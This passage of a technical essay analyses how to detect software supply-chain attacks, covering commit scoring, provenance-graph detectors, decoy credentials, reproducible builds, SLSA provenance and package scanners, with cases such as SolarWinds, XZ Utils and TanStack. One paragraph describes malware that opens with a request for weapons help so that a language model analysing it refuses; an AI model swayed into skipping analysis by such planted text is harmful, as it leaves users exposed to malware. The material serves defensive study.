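According to the study's abstract, the tool found 53% of the malicious commits while flagging less than 1% of commits in most repositories. The 53% figure comes from the looser setting and the 1% figure from the stricter one. The tool flagged under 1% of commits in only four of the 15 infected repositories, and it missed the attack in all four because it flagged nothing.

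One of the eight successes was event-stream, a popular JavaScript library to which a trusted contributor added a malicious dependency in 2018. The commit apparently responsible, titled "add flat map", broke a third of the rules. That was just enough to flag it under the looser threshold, but probably not under the stricter one.

The repositories and attacks were real, but 13 of the 15 infections came from a single piece of malware, Octopus Scanner. Most of the infected projects were tiny, with a median of 13 commits. The researchers also tuned the tool's settings on the same repositories they used to test it, so it might do worse on new ones. Gonzalez and colleagues called the results preliminary.

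The tool flagged 34 of the 8,978 commits to Angular.js, a JavaScript framework. Most of the 34 were routine changes to build tools and dependencies. In 24 of them, the author had both changed a sensitive file and worked on a file for the first time. The two often occur together, so counting them as separate warnings is the same mistake as adding up correlated surprises.

All seven malicious commits that the tool missed came from contributors who counted as trusted. A contributor as patient as Jia Tan would have counted as trusted too. Four years later, the practitioners at the summit still had no reliable way to recognise a malicious commit. They suggested requiring more than one person to check each change, and some treated every commit as potentially malicious, whoever had written it. Much of the later detection work, including Harden-Runner's baselines and the graph detectors below, monitors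 what machines do and leaves commits to reviewers.

### Graphs of system events

Each action that malware takes on a runner may look normal by itself. Programs constantly read files and open network connections, but a program that has just been downloaded from the internet rarely reads a file of keys and then contacts a new server. A graph detector is designed to learn which sequences of actions are normal. Researchers call these detectors "provenance-based", where provenance means a record of what happened inside a computer, not a signed build statement.

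Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *KAIROS*, describe a detector that works in five steps.

1. It converts the operating system's logs into a graph. The points are processes, files and network connections, and each event is an arrow between two points with a time attached.
2. The researchers train a neural network on harmless activity. For each arrow, the network summarises the recent history around both ends and tries to reconstruct the event from that summary.
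3. In use, the network does the same with new events. A large reconstruction error means that the event doesn't fit the patterns in the training data.
4. The system groups events into windows of time and links windows that share suspicious points. If the combined score of the linked windows exceeds a threshold, it raises an alert.
5. It draws a small graph of the most abnormal events for a person to examine.

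Linking separate time windows helps detect slow preparation. In one simulated attack from DARPA, the US military's research agency, the intruder broke in through the Firefox browser, waited a few days and then scanned the network. About 3,119 of the 32.4 million logged events belonged to the attack. Kairos reduced the logs to a summary graph of 20 points and 29 arrows, which was small enough to read but left out some of the attacker's activity.

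*ORTHRUS* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) presents a later detector that flags individual points in the graph, then follows the connections between them to reconstruct the attacker's path. The paper reports that, compared with five other systems, the detector cut the number of points an analyst had to inspect by several orders of magnitude.

Results on simulated attacks have not carried over well to practical use. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) re-tested eight leading graph detectors in a common framework, found nine shortcomings, and concluded that the systems were not viable for practical deployment, although earlier studies had reported near-perfect detection. A simple neural network matched or beat the detectors on five of seven DARPA datasets. In a USENIX article, researchers explained that scores from different studies cannot be compared fairly because the studies split and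 label the same datasets differently.

Build runners also differ from the computers in the DARPA simulations because many last for only one job, so each machine has little history. SynthChain's staged supply-chain attacks are more relevant to build pipelines, but that study tested simple text-matching rules, not graph detectors.

A graph detector might have flagged SUNSPOT on the SolarWinds build server, because SUNSPOT was an extra program that replaced a source file during a build. It would probably have missed a harmless change that came through the repository, such as an empty class, because compiling one produces the same kinds of events as compiling any other code. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the logs.

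### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that looks real and has no legitimate use. A defender might put one among a pipeline's secrets, or in a file on the runner where tools that steal keys usually look. The service that issued the decoy records any attempt to use it, and a single attempt is enough to alert the defender. If every repository has a different decoy, the alert also shows which repository the key was stolen from.

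Decoy credentials can reveal a theft that itself left no trace. The workflow at SpotBugs took every secret it could reach, so it would have taken a decoy too. After the LiteLLM attack in October 2026, the attacker began testing victims' AWS keys within five hours, and a decoy among them would have raised an alarm when it was tested.

A decoy credential works only if the thief tries to use it. The attacker who compromised SpotBugs wanted GitHub tokens and might never have tried a fake cloud key. Some thieves wait months before using stolen credentials, as this one did, and others may recognise a decoy and avoid it. Decoys also can't detect a harmless test release or a contributor who is building trust, since neither involves trying stolen credentials.

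Decoy keys should rarely cause false alarms, though a security scanner can trigger one by testing whether a key it found still works. The argument for decoys rests mostly on this expected low rate of false alarms and on what thieves are likely to do. Their detection rate would be difficult to measure, because when a decoy triggers no alert, the defender usually can't tell whether anyone stole it.

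### When the intruder is already in the baseline

Except for rules and decoys, these methods depend on records of normal behaviour, which may include an intruder's activity. Cheng and colleagues say that Kairos requires that nobody attack the machines while it learns. SolarWinds could not have met that condition in 2019. The intruders had been inside the company for at least nine months before their October test, so any baseline from that period would have included some of their activity.

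An intruder who arrives later can gradually come to look normal. In the scoring example, the first contact with the new server has a surprise of 11 bits. If nobody acts on it and the next 200 runs also contact the server, the estimated probability rises to about 201/2,202 and the surprise falls to 3.5 bits. The system then treats the connection as only slightly unusual, so the first alert was the best chance to catch it.

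StepSecurity's changelog helps with this because it records when each destination joined the baseline and links to the run that introduced it, so a reviewer can go back and check an old addition. Comparing jobs across an organisation also helps, since a server that one infected project contacts every day will still be rare elsewhere. This comparison fails if the same compromised tool runs everywhere, as Trivy did in many companies' pipelines.

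A team can also write the baseline itself by listing what a build needs and blocking everything else. Some practitioners at the summit wanted to go further and build without any network access. Any attempted connection would then be a violation, and there would be no learning period for an intruder to exploit. Others replied that this is hard to achieve.

### Training jobs and coding agents

AI development makes it harder to define normal behaviour. An ordinary test workflow may run dozens of times a day, but a large training job might run once a week. At StepSecurity's default of 100 runs, the learning period for that job would last almost two years. If the team chose 30 days, the baseline would cover only four or five runs. After four runs, a new destination has an estimated probability of 1/6, which is only 2.6 bits of surprise.

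Researchers also change training jobs deliberately. They try a different dataset, download another base model or move the work to another cloud provider, any of which can add new servers, programs and files. The data transfers are often so large that a theft of model weights might not stand out by volume alone.

Coding agents vary more because they choose their commands as they work. An agent may install a package for one task and read a website for the next. If an agent's job contacts a new destination every 40 runs, its baseline will always have changed within the last 50 runs, so it will never count as stable under StepSecurity's rule. StepSecurity has a separate filter for AI services and for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The filter helps a reviewer find those destinations but does not show whether the agent had a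 good reason to contact them.

Agents can also weaken the scoring of commits. Suppose a developer's commits change two files on average, with a standard deviation of one. A commit that changes five files is an outlier. If the developer starts using an agent and the average rises to 10 files with a standard deviation of 15, a commit has to change more than 40 files to be an outlier.

A team can keep the release job predictable by running training jobs and agents in separate environments without release credentials, and by keeping the release job itself short and repetitive. A connection from that job to a new destination would then still be a useful warning sign.

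### Why people still judge the alarms

The practitioners at the summit left developers to decide whether a flagged difference matters. Two false alarms from Harden-Runner show what that decision can require.

In November 2024, workflows belonging to several StepSecurity customers began contacting a website that reports a computer's public internet address. StepSecurity investigated and found that only GitHub's own runners made the connection, through a program that GitHub's documentation did not mention (Kurmi, 2024, *Harden-Runner Detects Anomalous Traffic to api.ipify.org Across Multiple Customers*). GitHub support said the program was a temporary internal tool for collecting diagnostic data.

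The other false alarm came in April 2025, six weeks after the tj-actions attack. Familiar build tools began downloading files from a new GitHub address. Akhigbe reports that StepSecurity suspected within minutes that GitHub had changed something, because the alerts had appeared for several customers at once. GitHub confirmed that it had moved some of its downloads.

The investigators were right both times, but the pattern they relied on is ambiguous, because the tj-actions attack also made many unrelated projects contact a new GitHub address at about the same time. GitHub's answer settled each false alarm, since only GitHub could know whether it had made the change. A single project with no view of other customers would have had even less evidence.

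All three episodes come from real pipelines, so they are more relevant to a software team than a DARPA simulation is. They show that the method can work, but they don't establish how often it does. StepSecurity sells the monitor and chose which cases to publish, and the cases don't include the number of missed attacks or the total number of false alarms.

To judge whether a build is abnormal, a developer also needs something to compare it with. Participants at the summit discussed keeping all build data for the life of a project, which they acknowledged would take a lot of storage. They were also concerned about build scripts, the instructions that turn source code into a finished file. Tools that trace which parts of a program call others don't work on these scripts, and teams rarely isolate the steps within a build from one another. One participant said, "Build scripts is where everyone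 has blind spots." A build script extracted the backdoor in XZ Utils.

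## Can comparing builds expose tampering that does no harm yet?

Comparing builds can expose tampering that does no harm yet if the attacker changed the software after it left the repository, and if untampered builds of that software normally match. A build is reproducible when the same source code, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes on any machine. Anyone with those inputs can repeat the build and compare the hash of the result with that of the published file. If the hashes differ, something went into one build but not the other.

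The comparison detects extra material regardless of what it does, so an empty class shows up as clearly as a backdoor. This works only if the standard is identical bytes. *They don't care about this* (2026) distinguishes that standard from "semantic" reproducibility, which requires only that two builds behave the same way. An empty class changes no behaviour, so two builds could pass the semantic test even if only one of them contained it.

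Users can also avoid relying on a single builder. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) describes a user who installs a file only after several independent parties have built the same one, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one of them. *Lila* (2026) presents a tool for this kind of decentralised monitoring. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, already compares builds and does not publish an app marked as reproducible if it fails the check, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). An independent server tests every app again after publication.

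Comparing hashes shows that two files differ, but not where. The Reproducible Builds project maintains a tool called diffoscope that unpacks both files and lists the differences. Someone who knows the software then has to explain them.

### A second build of Orion

Suppose that in October 2019 SolarWinds had rebuilt its new Orion release on a clean machine and compared the result with the signed version. The intruders had never altered the repository, so the clean library would have lacked the signed version's OrionImprovementBusinessLayer class. Timestamps might also have differed between the builds, but that wouldn't explain an extra class.

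A second build on the same server would probably have matched the first, because the intruders' implant would have swapped the same file again. Both libraries would have contained the class, and the matching hashes would have falsely reassured the company. A second server would have helped little if the intruders could log in to it with the same stolen password. The clean machine would also have needed its own trusted copy of the compiler, because a tampered compiler could make the same change in every build.

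Customers could not have run this test, because Orion's source code is private. SolarWinds would have had to do it, or give the code to someone it trusted.

After the attack, SolarWinds adopted much of this approach. In 2022 it described a new build system that runs builds in parallel to reveal unexpected differences. Each build environment exists for only one task, and the system keeps a record of each step. An intruder would have to get into several environments and do so again each time SolarWinds replaced them. This is the company's account of its design, and it doesn't show that the system has caught anyone.

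### The archive that XZ users built

Rebuilding would have worked less well against the XZ Utils backdoor. If two Linux distributions had built from Jia Tan's release archive on two clean machines, both would have run the script hidden in it and produced the same backdoored library, so the hashes would have matched.

The useful comparison was between the released archive and the public repository. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) traces the tampering to a build macro, a reusable piece of build instructions that many projects share. Someone who had generated a fresh archive from the repository and compared it with the released one would have found that the macro differed between the two.

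Every legitimate XZ release contained files that were missing from the repository. XZ uses build tools called Autotools, and maintainers of Autotools projects normally generate some files at release time and put them only in the archive. A reviewer building a fresh archive for comparison would therefore have had to generate the same files with the same tool versions, then examine any remaining differences.

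Even a careful comparison would have caught the XZ attacker only at the end. The faster checksum mechanism, the odd test files and the stray full stop were all in the repository, so an archive freshly built from it would have contained them too.

### How much software can anyone rebuild?

Debian consistently reproduces more than 95% of its packages, according to figures that Malka and colleagues cite. They tested a larger collection by rebuilding packages for Nix, a system that records exactly what each package is built from. Across 709,816 package builds from snapshots between 2017 and 2023, they reproduced between 69% and 91% of each snapshot bit for bit, with an upward trend. The test was demanding because they compared their results with files that Nix's servers had built up to seven years earlier. Build dates embedded in the files caused about 15% of the failures.

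Packages on PyPI and npm are harder to rebuild because maintainers build them wherever they like and the registries keep no full record of how. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an outsider could rebuild them using only public information. They took the newest version of 34,005 packages, searched automatically for the right commit and build tools, and tried to rebuild each one. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was byte-identical or differed only in archive details such as timestamps or in a fixed list of files and fields that they considered non-executable.

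These are the results for packages without provenance.

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Matches as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The study's headline range of 53% to 87% covers only rebuilds that finished. Solarin and colleagues also left out packages with no usable link to a public repository, which make up 15% to 42% of packages depending on the registry, so the share for a whole registry would be even lower.

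The researchers could not finish some rebuilds of these packages, mostly because they could not find the right commit. They also examined 134 packages whose finished rebuilds were not byte-identical and identified 185 causes. The most common was a different version of a build tool or dependency, with 47 cases. In another 38 cases, the project's workflow had edited the source before building it, and in 28 it had generated files that the standard build commands did not. Timestamps accounted for 18 cases.

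Some of these innocent causes look like tampering. A workflow that edits source code just before a build does roughly what SUNSPOT did. In 1,000 finished rebuilds of ordinary PyPI packages, about 350 would not match, so a mismatch by itself is weak evidence of tampering. It is much stronger evidence in a project whose earlier releases all matched.

A looser comparison reduces these false alarms, but it can also hide an intruder's rehearsal. An intruder who wants to test stolen publishing rights could change only a package's description, and the matching rule that Solarin and colleagues used would ignore the change. Their list of ignored files also includes automatically generated version files on PyPI, which contain Python code, so a defender would still need to read any changes to them.

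Published reproducibility rates are hard to compare. *SoK* (2025), a review of reproducibility in scripting languages, points out that testers can call a build reproducible only because they never varied the condition that breaks it. Solarin and colleagues built each package twice on their own server and found that at least 93% of the pairs in every registry were identical, but far fewer builds matched the published file.

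Google's OSS Rebuild service rebuilds popular packages, partly using instructions corrected by hand. On 600 widely used packages, Solarin and colleagues' tool verified 55% and OSS Rebuild verified 26%, while 39% could not be verified by either tool. The researchers were testing their own tool, and OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it already supported.

### What a provenance level promises

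Checking provenance is less work for the user, who verifies a signed statement about the build instead of repeating the build. SLSA grades how hard that statement is to fake. At Build Level 1 the project publishes provenance, but someone could forge it. At Level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs it. At Level 3 the service must also stop builds from influencing one another and keep the signing keys away from the steps in a project's own workflow.

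Provenance would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds intruders' test. They swapped a file during the build, so the provenance statement would still have listed the correct commit.

The commit recorded in provenance also helps only slightly with rebuilding. In Solarin and colleagues' study, packages with provenance matched much more often than those without it, but most of the advantage came from the build practices of the projects that had adopted provenance. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the recorded commit, the share that matched fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The recorded commit was also sometimes wrong for an innocent reason. It was the commit that had started the workflow, which then updated the version number, made a second commit and published from that.

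Maintainers can also use Sigstore's public log to detect an intruder. When a workflow uses keyless signing, the certificate identifies its repository and workflow. Maintainers can run a monitor that reports every new signature under the project's identity, then check whether anyone on the project intended to make a release. They can also compare the identity on each new package with the expected repository, workflow and branch.

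An intruder who uses a stolen token to upload a package outside the pipeline may leave no entry in the log. The warning sign would then be a missing attestation on a package that normally has one.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

The May 2026 attack on TanStack produced 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, all with valid provenance. Unit 42 called it the first documented worm to publish npm packages with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The attestations correctly listed TanStack's usual release workflow and main branch, but the malicious code had entered through the build cache, which they did not describe.

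SLSA Level 3 requires that one build not be able to poison a cache that another build uses. The TanStack build therefore failed to meet the level stated in its provenance, but a user could not detect this by checking the signature.

The attacker's code had taken the release workflow's identity token and published directly to npm, so a monitor looking for unexpected identities would have found none. But the workflow's tests had failed and it had skipped its own publishing step, so a monitor that compared new npm releases with the workflow's results could have flagged the attacker's 84 releases. Rebuilding the packages from TanStack's main branch would also have exposed the tampering, because each published package had gained a dependency that was not in the source.

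Both checks work only after publication. To detect the altered files during the eight hours they sat in the cache, TanStack would have had to compare the cached dependencies with freshly downloaded copies.

Unit 42 blames the attack on a trusted-publishing setting that accepted the whole repository instead of only one workflow on a protected branch. That doesn't fit the rest of its account, in which the token came from the release workflow on the main branch, because a stricter setting would have accepted that token too. A stricter setting might have helped Red Hat in June 2026, when an attacker used an employee's GitHub account to push commits outside the reviewed history and published at least 32 npm packages with valid provenance. In the sample that Unit 42 analysed, one file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, which a simple comparison of versions would have shown.

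In the GHAPPIER attack, the malicious line was in the source code itself. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the package's attestation is still in Sigstore's log and correctly names the attacker's commit. Anyone who rebuilt the package from that commit would have reproduced the malware.

Notifying the maintainer of each new signature might still have helped, because they would have known that they had not made a release. The malicious version was the latest one for less than 36 minutes, so they would have had to respond quickly. CloudSEK recommends an earlier alert, triggered by any change to the events that start a release workflow. In this case, it would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended.

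### Which repository did LiteLLM's release name?

The build records for LiteLLM's malicious container image of October 2026 listed the lookalike repository. A monitor checking those records for BerriAI/litellm could have flagged the extra hyphen as soon as the image appeared at 11:46 UTC, 20 minutes before Lidor Machluf reported the attack but seven minutes after the first malicious files reached PyPI.

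It is not publicly known whether any attestation on PyPI also named the lookalike, and there is reason to doubt it. With trusted publishing, the attestation identifies the repository where the workflow runs. LiteLLM's workflow ran in a separate private repository and fetched the source code from elsewhere, so an attestation would probably have named the private repository, as it would for an untampered release. After the March attack, LiteLLM had planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release came from the company, but the October release did come from the company's pipeline.

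The change of source was visible before the build. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the attacker first tried to get the change through the normal approval process. When the repository's strict approval rules blocked it, the attacker overrode them. A rule that allowed only one source address could have raised an alarm at either step, if it ran where the organisation's owner could not switch it off.

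Comparing the package with the clean official source would also have exposed the attack. Help Net Security reports that the release came in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, with malicious code in files that Python runs at start-up. Solarin and colleagues found that packages with compiled, platform-specific code match far less often than pure Python ones, but an unexplained start-up file would be easy to spot even among other differences. The same comparison would have worked in March, when researchers at Endor Labs found code in LiteLLM's packages that was not on GitHub, as ITPro reported.

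### Limiting what build code can read

Rebuilding reveals tampering after a build has finished. Pappas and Gazzillo propose "development phase isolation", which would restrict each stage of a build, such as configuring, compiling or testing the software, to a list of permitted files, settings and commands while it runs. The compiler, for example, has no obvious need to read test data, and the XZ backdoor depended on test data ending up in the compiled library.

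Their prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python and covers only access to files. It records each file's last access time, runs one stage of the build, and checks the times again. It then reports any file that the stage broke the rules by accessing. The researchers wrote one rule for XZ, which barred the compile stage from the folder of test files. When they built the backdoored version, Foreman reported exactly the two files that held the malicious code.

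This is a single test, and the researchers already knew where the backdoor was. They also chose the stage carefully. In their diagram of an ideal defence, the first block comes earlier, when the configuration stage tries to open the test files. But XZ's configuration stage also legitimately reads test files, and they report that barring it from doing so would have caused dozens of false alarms.

Foreman also depends on accurate access times, and many Linux systems don't update them at every read. Foreman doesn't distinguish reading a file from changing it, so it would probably have missed the SolarWinds swap, in which the compiler opened a file it was supposed to open. Pappas and Gazzillo plan to add that distinction, work out the rules automatically and test the method on many more projects.

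As an early warning, the method has the same weakness as comparing archives. Foreman could have reported when the build opened XZ's test files, but it could not have detected the attacker's efforts to gain permission to add them in the preceding months.

### Checking a file of weights

Most of these methods assume that the build can be repeated, but developers can rarely repeat the training of a large AI model bit for bit. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In common double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow over many training steps. Even if the result were repeatable, a second training run could cost as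 much as the first.

A developer can still record the hash of the weights when training ends, as with any other file, and check it before release and again before the model runs. If an intruder alters a single number to find out whether anyone is watching, the hash changes even if the model behaves exactly as before. This works only if the developer keeps the recorded hashes where an intruder who can change the weights can't reach them, since otherwise the intruder can replace both.

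Signing the model also shows who vouched for it. The signature should cover the tokenizer, the settings and any code in the repository as well as the weights, because an attacker could change the model's behaviour through any of them. But if someone tampered with the weights before the developer signed them, the signature will still be valid, as it was for TanStack's packages.

Records of training inputs can help detect and trace tampering that happened earlier. A developer can store hashes of the datasets, training code and base model, along with each run's settings. If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned examples, the records show which models used it. They can also reveal that someone replaced a dataset between approval and training. They can't show that the approved data was clean, or that the training machines did only what the code specified.

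Some steps after training are easier to repeat, such as converting weights to another file format, merging an adapter into them, or rounding the numbers to make the model smaller. With fixed software and settings, these steps can often give identical results, so a developer could repeat them on a second machine and compare hashes, as SolarWinds could have done with Orion. To check training itself, a developer could save the model at intervals, rerun a short stretch, and see whether the result is close to the original. The developer would have to allow for ordinary rounding differences, and a small deliberate change might fall within that allowance.

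## Can scanning and waiting catch packages that start out harmless?

Scanners can catch some of these packages, either because the packages already contain unused harmful code or because something about their origin looks wrong. Waiting before installing a new version helps only if somebody discovers the harm during the wait.

A scanner has little to detect in a completely clean package. In June 2026 an attacker uploaded imitations of the Python libraries Flask, Requests and NumPy to PyPI under misspelled names such as "rsquests". According to GitLab's *Une campagne imitant Shai-Hulud cible les développeurs Python via le typosquatting PyPI* (2026), the first versions were harmless and had the same version numbers as the latest official releases. Once PyPI had listed them without incident, the attacker uploaded new versions containing a worm that steals credentials. A scanner that read only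 the code would have passed the first versions, but one that compared package names could have flagged them immediately.

### What a scanner can find before any harm

The method that takes the fewest resources is to read a package's files without running them. A static scanner looks for known patterns, such as an installation script that opens key files and then contacts an outside server. It can also find harmful code that the package does not yet run. Aikido found a downloader hidden among the dictionary entries of a PyPI package called spellcheckpy. The first three versions unpacked the downloader but never ran it, so a static scanner had three chances to find it before version 1.2.0 ran it.

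Twinkle, an AI agent that writes on the security researcher Matt Suiche's website, argued in May 2026 that simple matching rules for five patterns would help a lot in detecting malicious packages, because such packages repeat the same designs. It searched the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database and counted 549 npm records that describe an installation script and 482 that describe theft from cryptocurrency wallets. But all of Twinkle's npm categories together cover about 1,200 of roughly 214,000 malicious-package records, or 0.6%. That share is too small to establish that attackers repeat themselves as much as Twinkle claims, though they may well do so.

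Attackers also make their code hard to read. In a campaign called Hades, aimed at bioinformatics and AI software, some packages had their harmful code in a compiled file, where a scanner of Python source would miss it. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud 'Hades' variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* adds that one package contained only a loader, which searched the computer for a payload. The malware began with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at Socket thought the attackers wanted any language model analysing the file to refuse, and noted that ordinary pattern-matching rules still worked.

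Other scanners install the package in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what programs do. Disguised code is less of a problem for these scanners, because it still has to open files and connections to steal anything. But a sandbox misses code that stays inactive during the test, so it would not have caught the downloader in spellcheckpy's first three versions. One malicious version of the npm package node-ipc did nothing unless it ran in a project the attacker had chosen in advance, according to The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026).

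Malware can also wait. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes packages that delayed their second stage for 48 to 96 hours, far longer than most scanners could monitor every new upload. A sandbox could still have caught these packages, because they stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds of installation. They also skipped the delay on CI/CD systems, so a sandbox that looked like a CI/CD runner would have recorded both stages at once.

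A scanner can also score a package's metadata, such as the age of the publisher's account, the time since the last release and how closely the name resembles a popular one. This can raise an alarm even when the code is clean. The malicious node-ipc versions came from an account that had never released that package before, and the previous update was 21 months old. Malicious versions of a plugin for MemOS, a memory system for AI agents, came from the usual account, but SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that they lacked a field that npm normally fills with the source commit. These signs would also have been present if the attackers had uploaded harmless trial versions instead.

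A new maintainer or a developer publishing from a laptop can leave the same signs, so metadata usually justifies only a closer look. Good metadata can also mislead. PkgRadar, a commercial scanner, lowers a release's risk score when its public reputation makes malware seem unlikely, and it lists the number of published versions among its trust signals. PkgRadar's *pypi:darkglitch@1.2.0* shows a package with 44 versions and no important findings in its code. The scanner rated it high-risk only because OSV already listed it as malicious. An attacker can easily publish dozens of harmless versions to build such a record.

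The remaining method compares each version with the previous one, and it works best when someone hijacks an established package. Version 8.14.0 of jscrambler, a tool that obscures JavaScript code, added two files that were not in the public source, one of them about 7.8 megabytes. Socket flagged the release six minutes after publication, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026).

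Comparing versions would also show a harmless trial change, but someone would have to think the change mattered. A package's first version has nothing to be compared with, and attackers can use it to build an audience. The harmless first version of the npm package bigmathutils was downloaded more than 10,000 times before the second version introduced malware, according to The Hacker News' *Lazarus Campaign Plants Malicious Packages in npm and PyPI Ecosystems* (2026). Comparing the two versions would have shown the new payload, but only if someone was still checking a package that had already passed.

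### Measured results

*Bad Snakes* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2023) tested existing malware scanners for PyPI and interviewed the registry's administrators. The scanners wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. Stricter settings reduced the false alarms, but the scanners then missed too much malware to be useful. The few administrators wanted almost no false alarms, so they relied on outside researchers to run scanners, discard the mistakes and report the rest.

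Language models have done better on npm. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, tested a scanner on 5,115 packages, of which 2,180 were malicious. With GPT-4, it had a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of its alarms were correct, and an F1 score of 97%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of malicious packages the scanner found, so the recall follows from the other two:

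$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{precision}}{2 \times \text{precision} - F_1} = \frac{0.97 \times 0.99}{1.98 - 0.97} \approx 0.95$$

The scanner found about 95% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged roughly 20 of the 2,935 harmless ones, or about 0.7%. Several of the researchers worked at Socket, which sells a package scanner. More than 40% of the packages in the test were malicious, a far higher share than among ordinary new releases.

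Neither study measured how a scanner would treat the harmless first version of a package that later turns malicious. Such datasets include packages as malicious because somebody found harmful code in them. A clean version of bigmathutils would probably have been classed as harmless, so flagging it would have counted as a false alarm.

Even harmful-looking code can have an innocent explanation. JFrog, another security company, found a PyPI package that collected cloud account numbers and settings from CI/CD systems. JFrog's *Multi-Stage Malware Attack on PyPI* reported it as malware, but the package turned out to be a company's own security test. As with Alex Birsan's packages, no one could tell from the code that the company had agreed to it.

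### Eleven minutes and three years

On 8 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a cloud service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an account by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The isolation didn't protect Tensorlake's customers, because the malware ran as soon as they installed the package on their own computers or runners.

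Three days before that, the security company Checkmarx had described a much slower campaign, MALFEX. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) dates the campaign's first malicious package to August 2023. Checkmarx attributed 12 npm packages, eight of them malicious, to one operator. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports that three of the eight were still on npm when the researchers last checked. A company that relied on OSV alone would have missed two of these, which had no warning there, and two of the four malicious versions of the third.

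The three years cover the whole campaign, and individual packages did not necessarily escape notice for that long. Even so, several differences probably helped the Tensorlake attack stand out. Tensorlake's package had an earlier clean version to compare with, and the company knew it had not made the release. The attacker also reused methods from Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that security companies were already watching for. The MALFEX operator owned the packages from the start, so there was no legitimate maintainer to report an unexpected version.

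The MALFEX packages were also less conspicuous. More than 90% of the campaign's 40,767 downloads were of function-flag, a working library for drawing pictures with text characters. During installation it ran an example in a font called "Bloody", which triggered a hidden function that downloaded a Windows program. Tensorlake's malware also ran during installation, so timing doesn't explain the difference. But a scanner would have had to follow function-flag's code into what looked like a demonstration, and the Windows program might have done nothing in a Linux sandbox.

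Slow campaigns are also hard to piece together because registries delete malicious packages along with their metadata. In an earlier investigation, Checkmarx found that several companies had each reported a small part of one campaign, and that the deleted evidence was almost impossible to recover. Checkmarx now keeps its own copies. Deletion protects users, but a researcher who later finds one odd package may have no record of the others.

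Fast detection doesn't always end a campaign either, because the attacker can publish more packages. In July 2023 an automated scanner at the security company Phylum flagged a set of npm packages that appeared to be tests. Vumetric's *Malicious npm Packages Found Exfiltrating Sensitive Data from Developers* (2023) quotes Phylum as saying that the packages "demonstrated increasing functionality and refinement". Within hours they had disappeared and come back under other names. Updates to Phylum's *Targeted npm Malware Attempts to Steal Company Source Code and Secrets* (2023) list further packages until 24 August.

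### DevGating

In December 2026, the security company Island described a PyPI campaign that shows how much an attacker can hide from all these methods at once. Island called the technique DevGating. The campaign began on 25 September and used eight packages in four waves. The packages were working tools, including a mail parser called mailreader, and none imitated the name of a popular package.

The attacker split the harmful code between packages from two different accounts. One package, mailreader, contained a disguised data file in Python's "pickle" format, which can run code when opened. The other, confext, contained the code that opened the file. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) quotes Island's conclusion that "neither package holds the whole story." If PyPI removed one package, the attacker could pair the other with a replacement.

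*Divide and Hide* (Plate, 2023) describes an earlier example of code split between packages, which stayed on PyPI for three months and had nearly 2,000 downloads. The Hacker News reported that in July 2025 another attacker published termncolor, a harmless-looking package that brought in a malicious one as a dependency. A scanner can deal with both tricks by examining a package together with everything it installs.

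DevGating also encrypted the payload, using a key derived from the name of a component that a Python program normally loads when it uses the Requests library. A sandbox that imported mailreader by itself would not have loaded that component, so the payload would have stayed encrypted. It would decrypt in a developer's real project if the project used Requests, as projects often do.

Even a sandbox that unlocked the payload would have found nothing obviously harmful. The malware fetched its final instructions from a web service that the attacker could edit at any time, and in the current wave those instructions were a harmless placeholder, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An earlier wave had delivered a program that let the attacker control the victim's computer, which is good evidence of what the placeholder was for. Without it, the attacker's intent would have been much harder to establish.

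The unlocked code added a file that made Python run the attacker's code every time it started, even after the user had removed the package. A mail parser has no obvious reason to add such a file, so a sandbox could flag it without knowing what the attacker would eventually send. Island recommended testing packages with common libraries already loaded, reviewing them together with their dependencies, and watching for unexpected start-up files. It also advised treating pickle files in small tools as code.

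Nobody knows how well the campaign worked. No package had more than a few hundred downloads by 16 November, and Island could not tell whether anyone had installed the latest pair in a project that would unlock it. Island reported the packages to PyPI on 1 December, the day the attacker published an update with new features and the same hidden code. The packages were still available the next day.

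### How long should a new version wait?

A cooldown is a rule that stops users from installing a new package version until it has been public for a set time, often several days. During the wait, they keep the older version and hope that a scanner, a maintainer or somebody else will find any malware in the new one.

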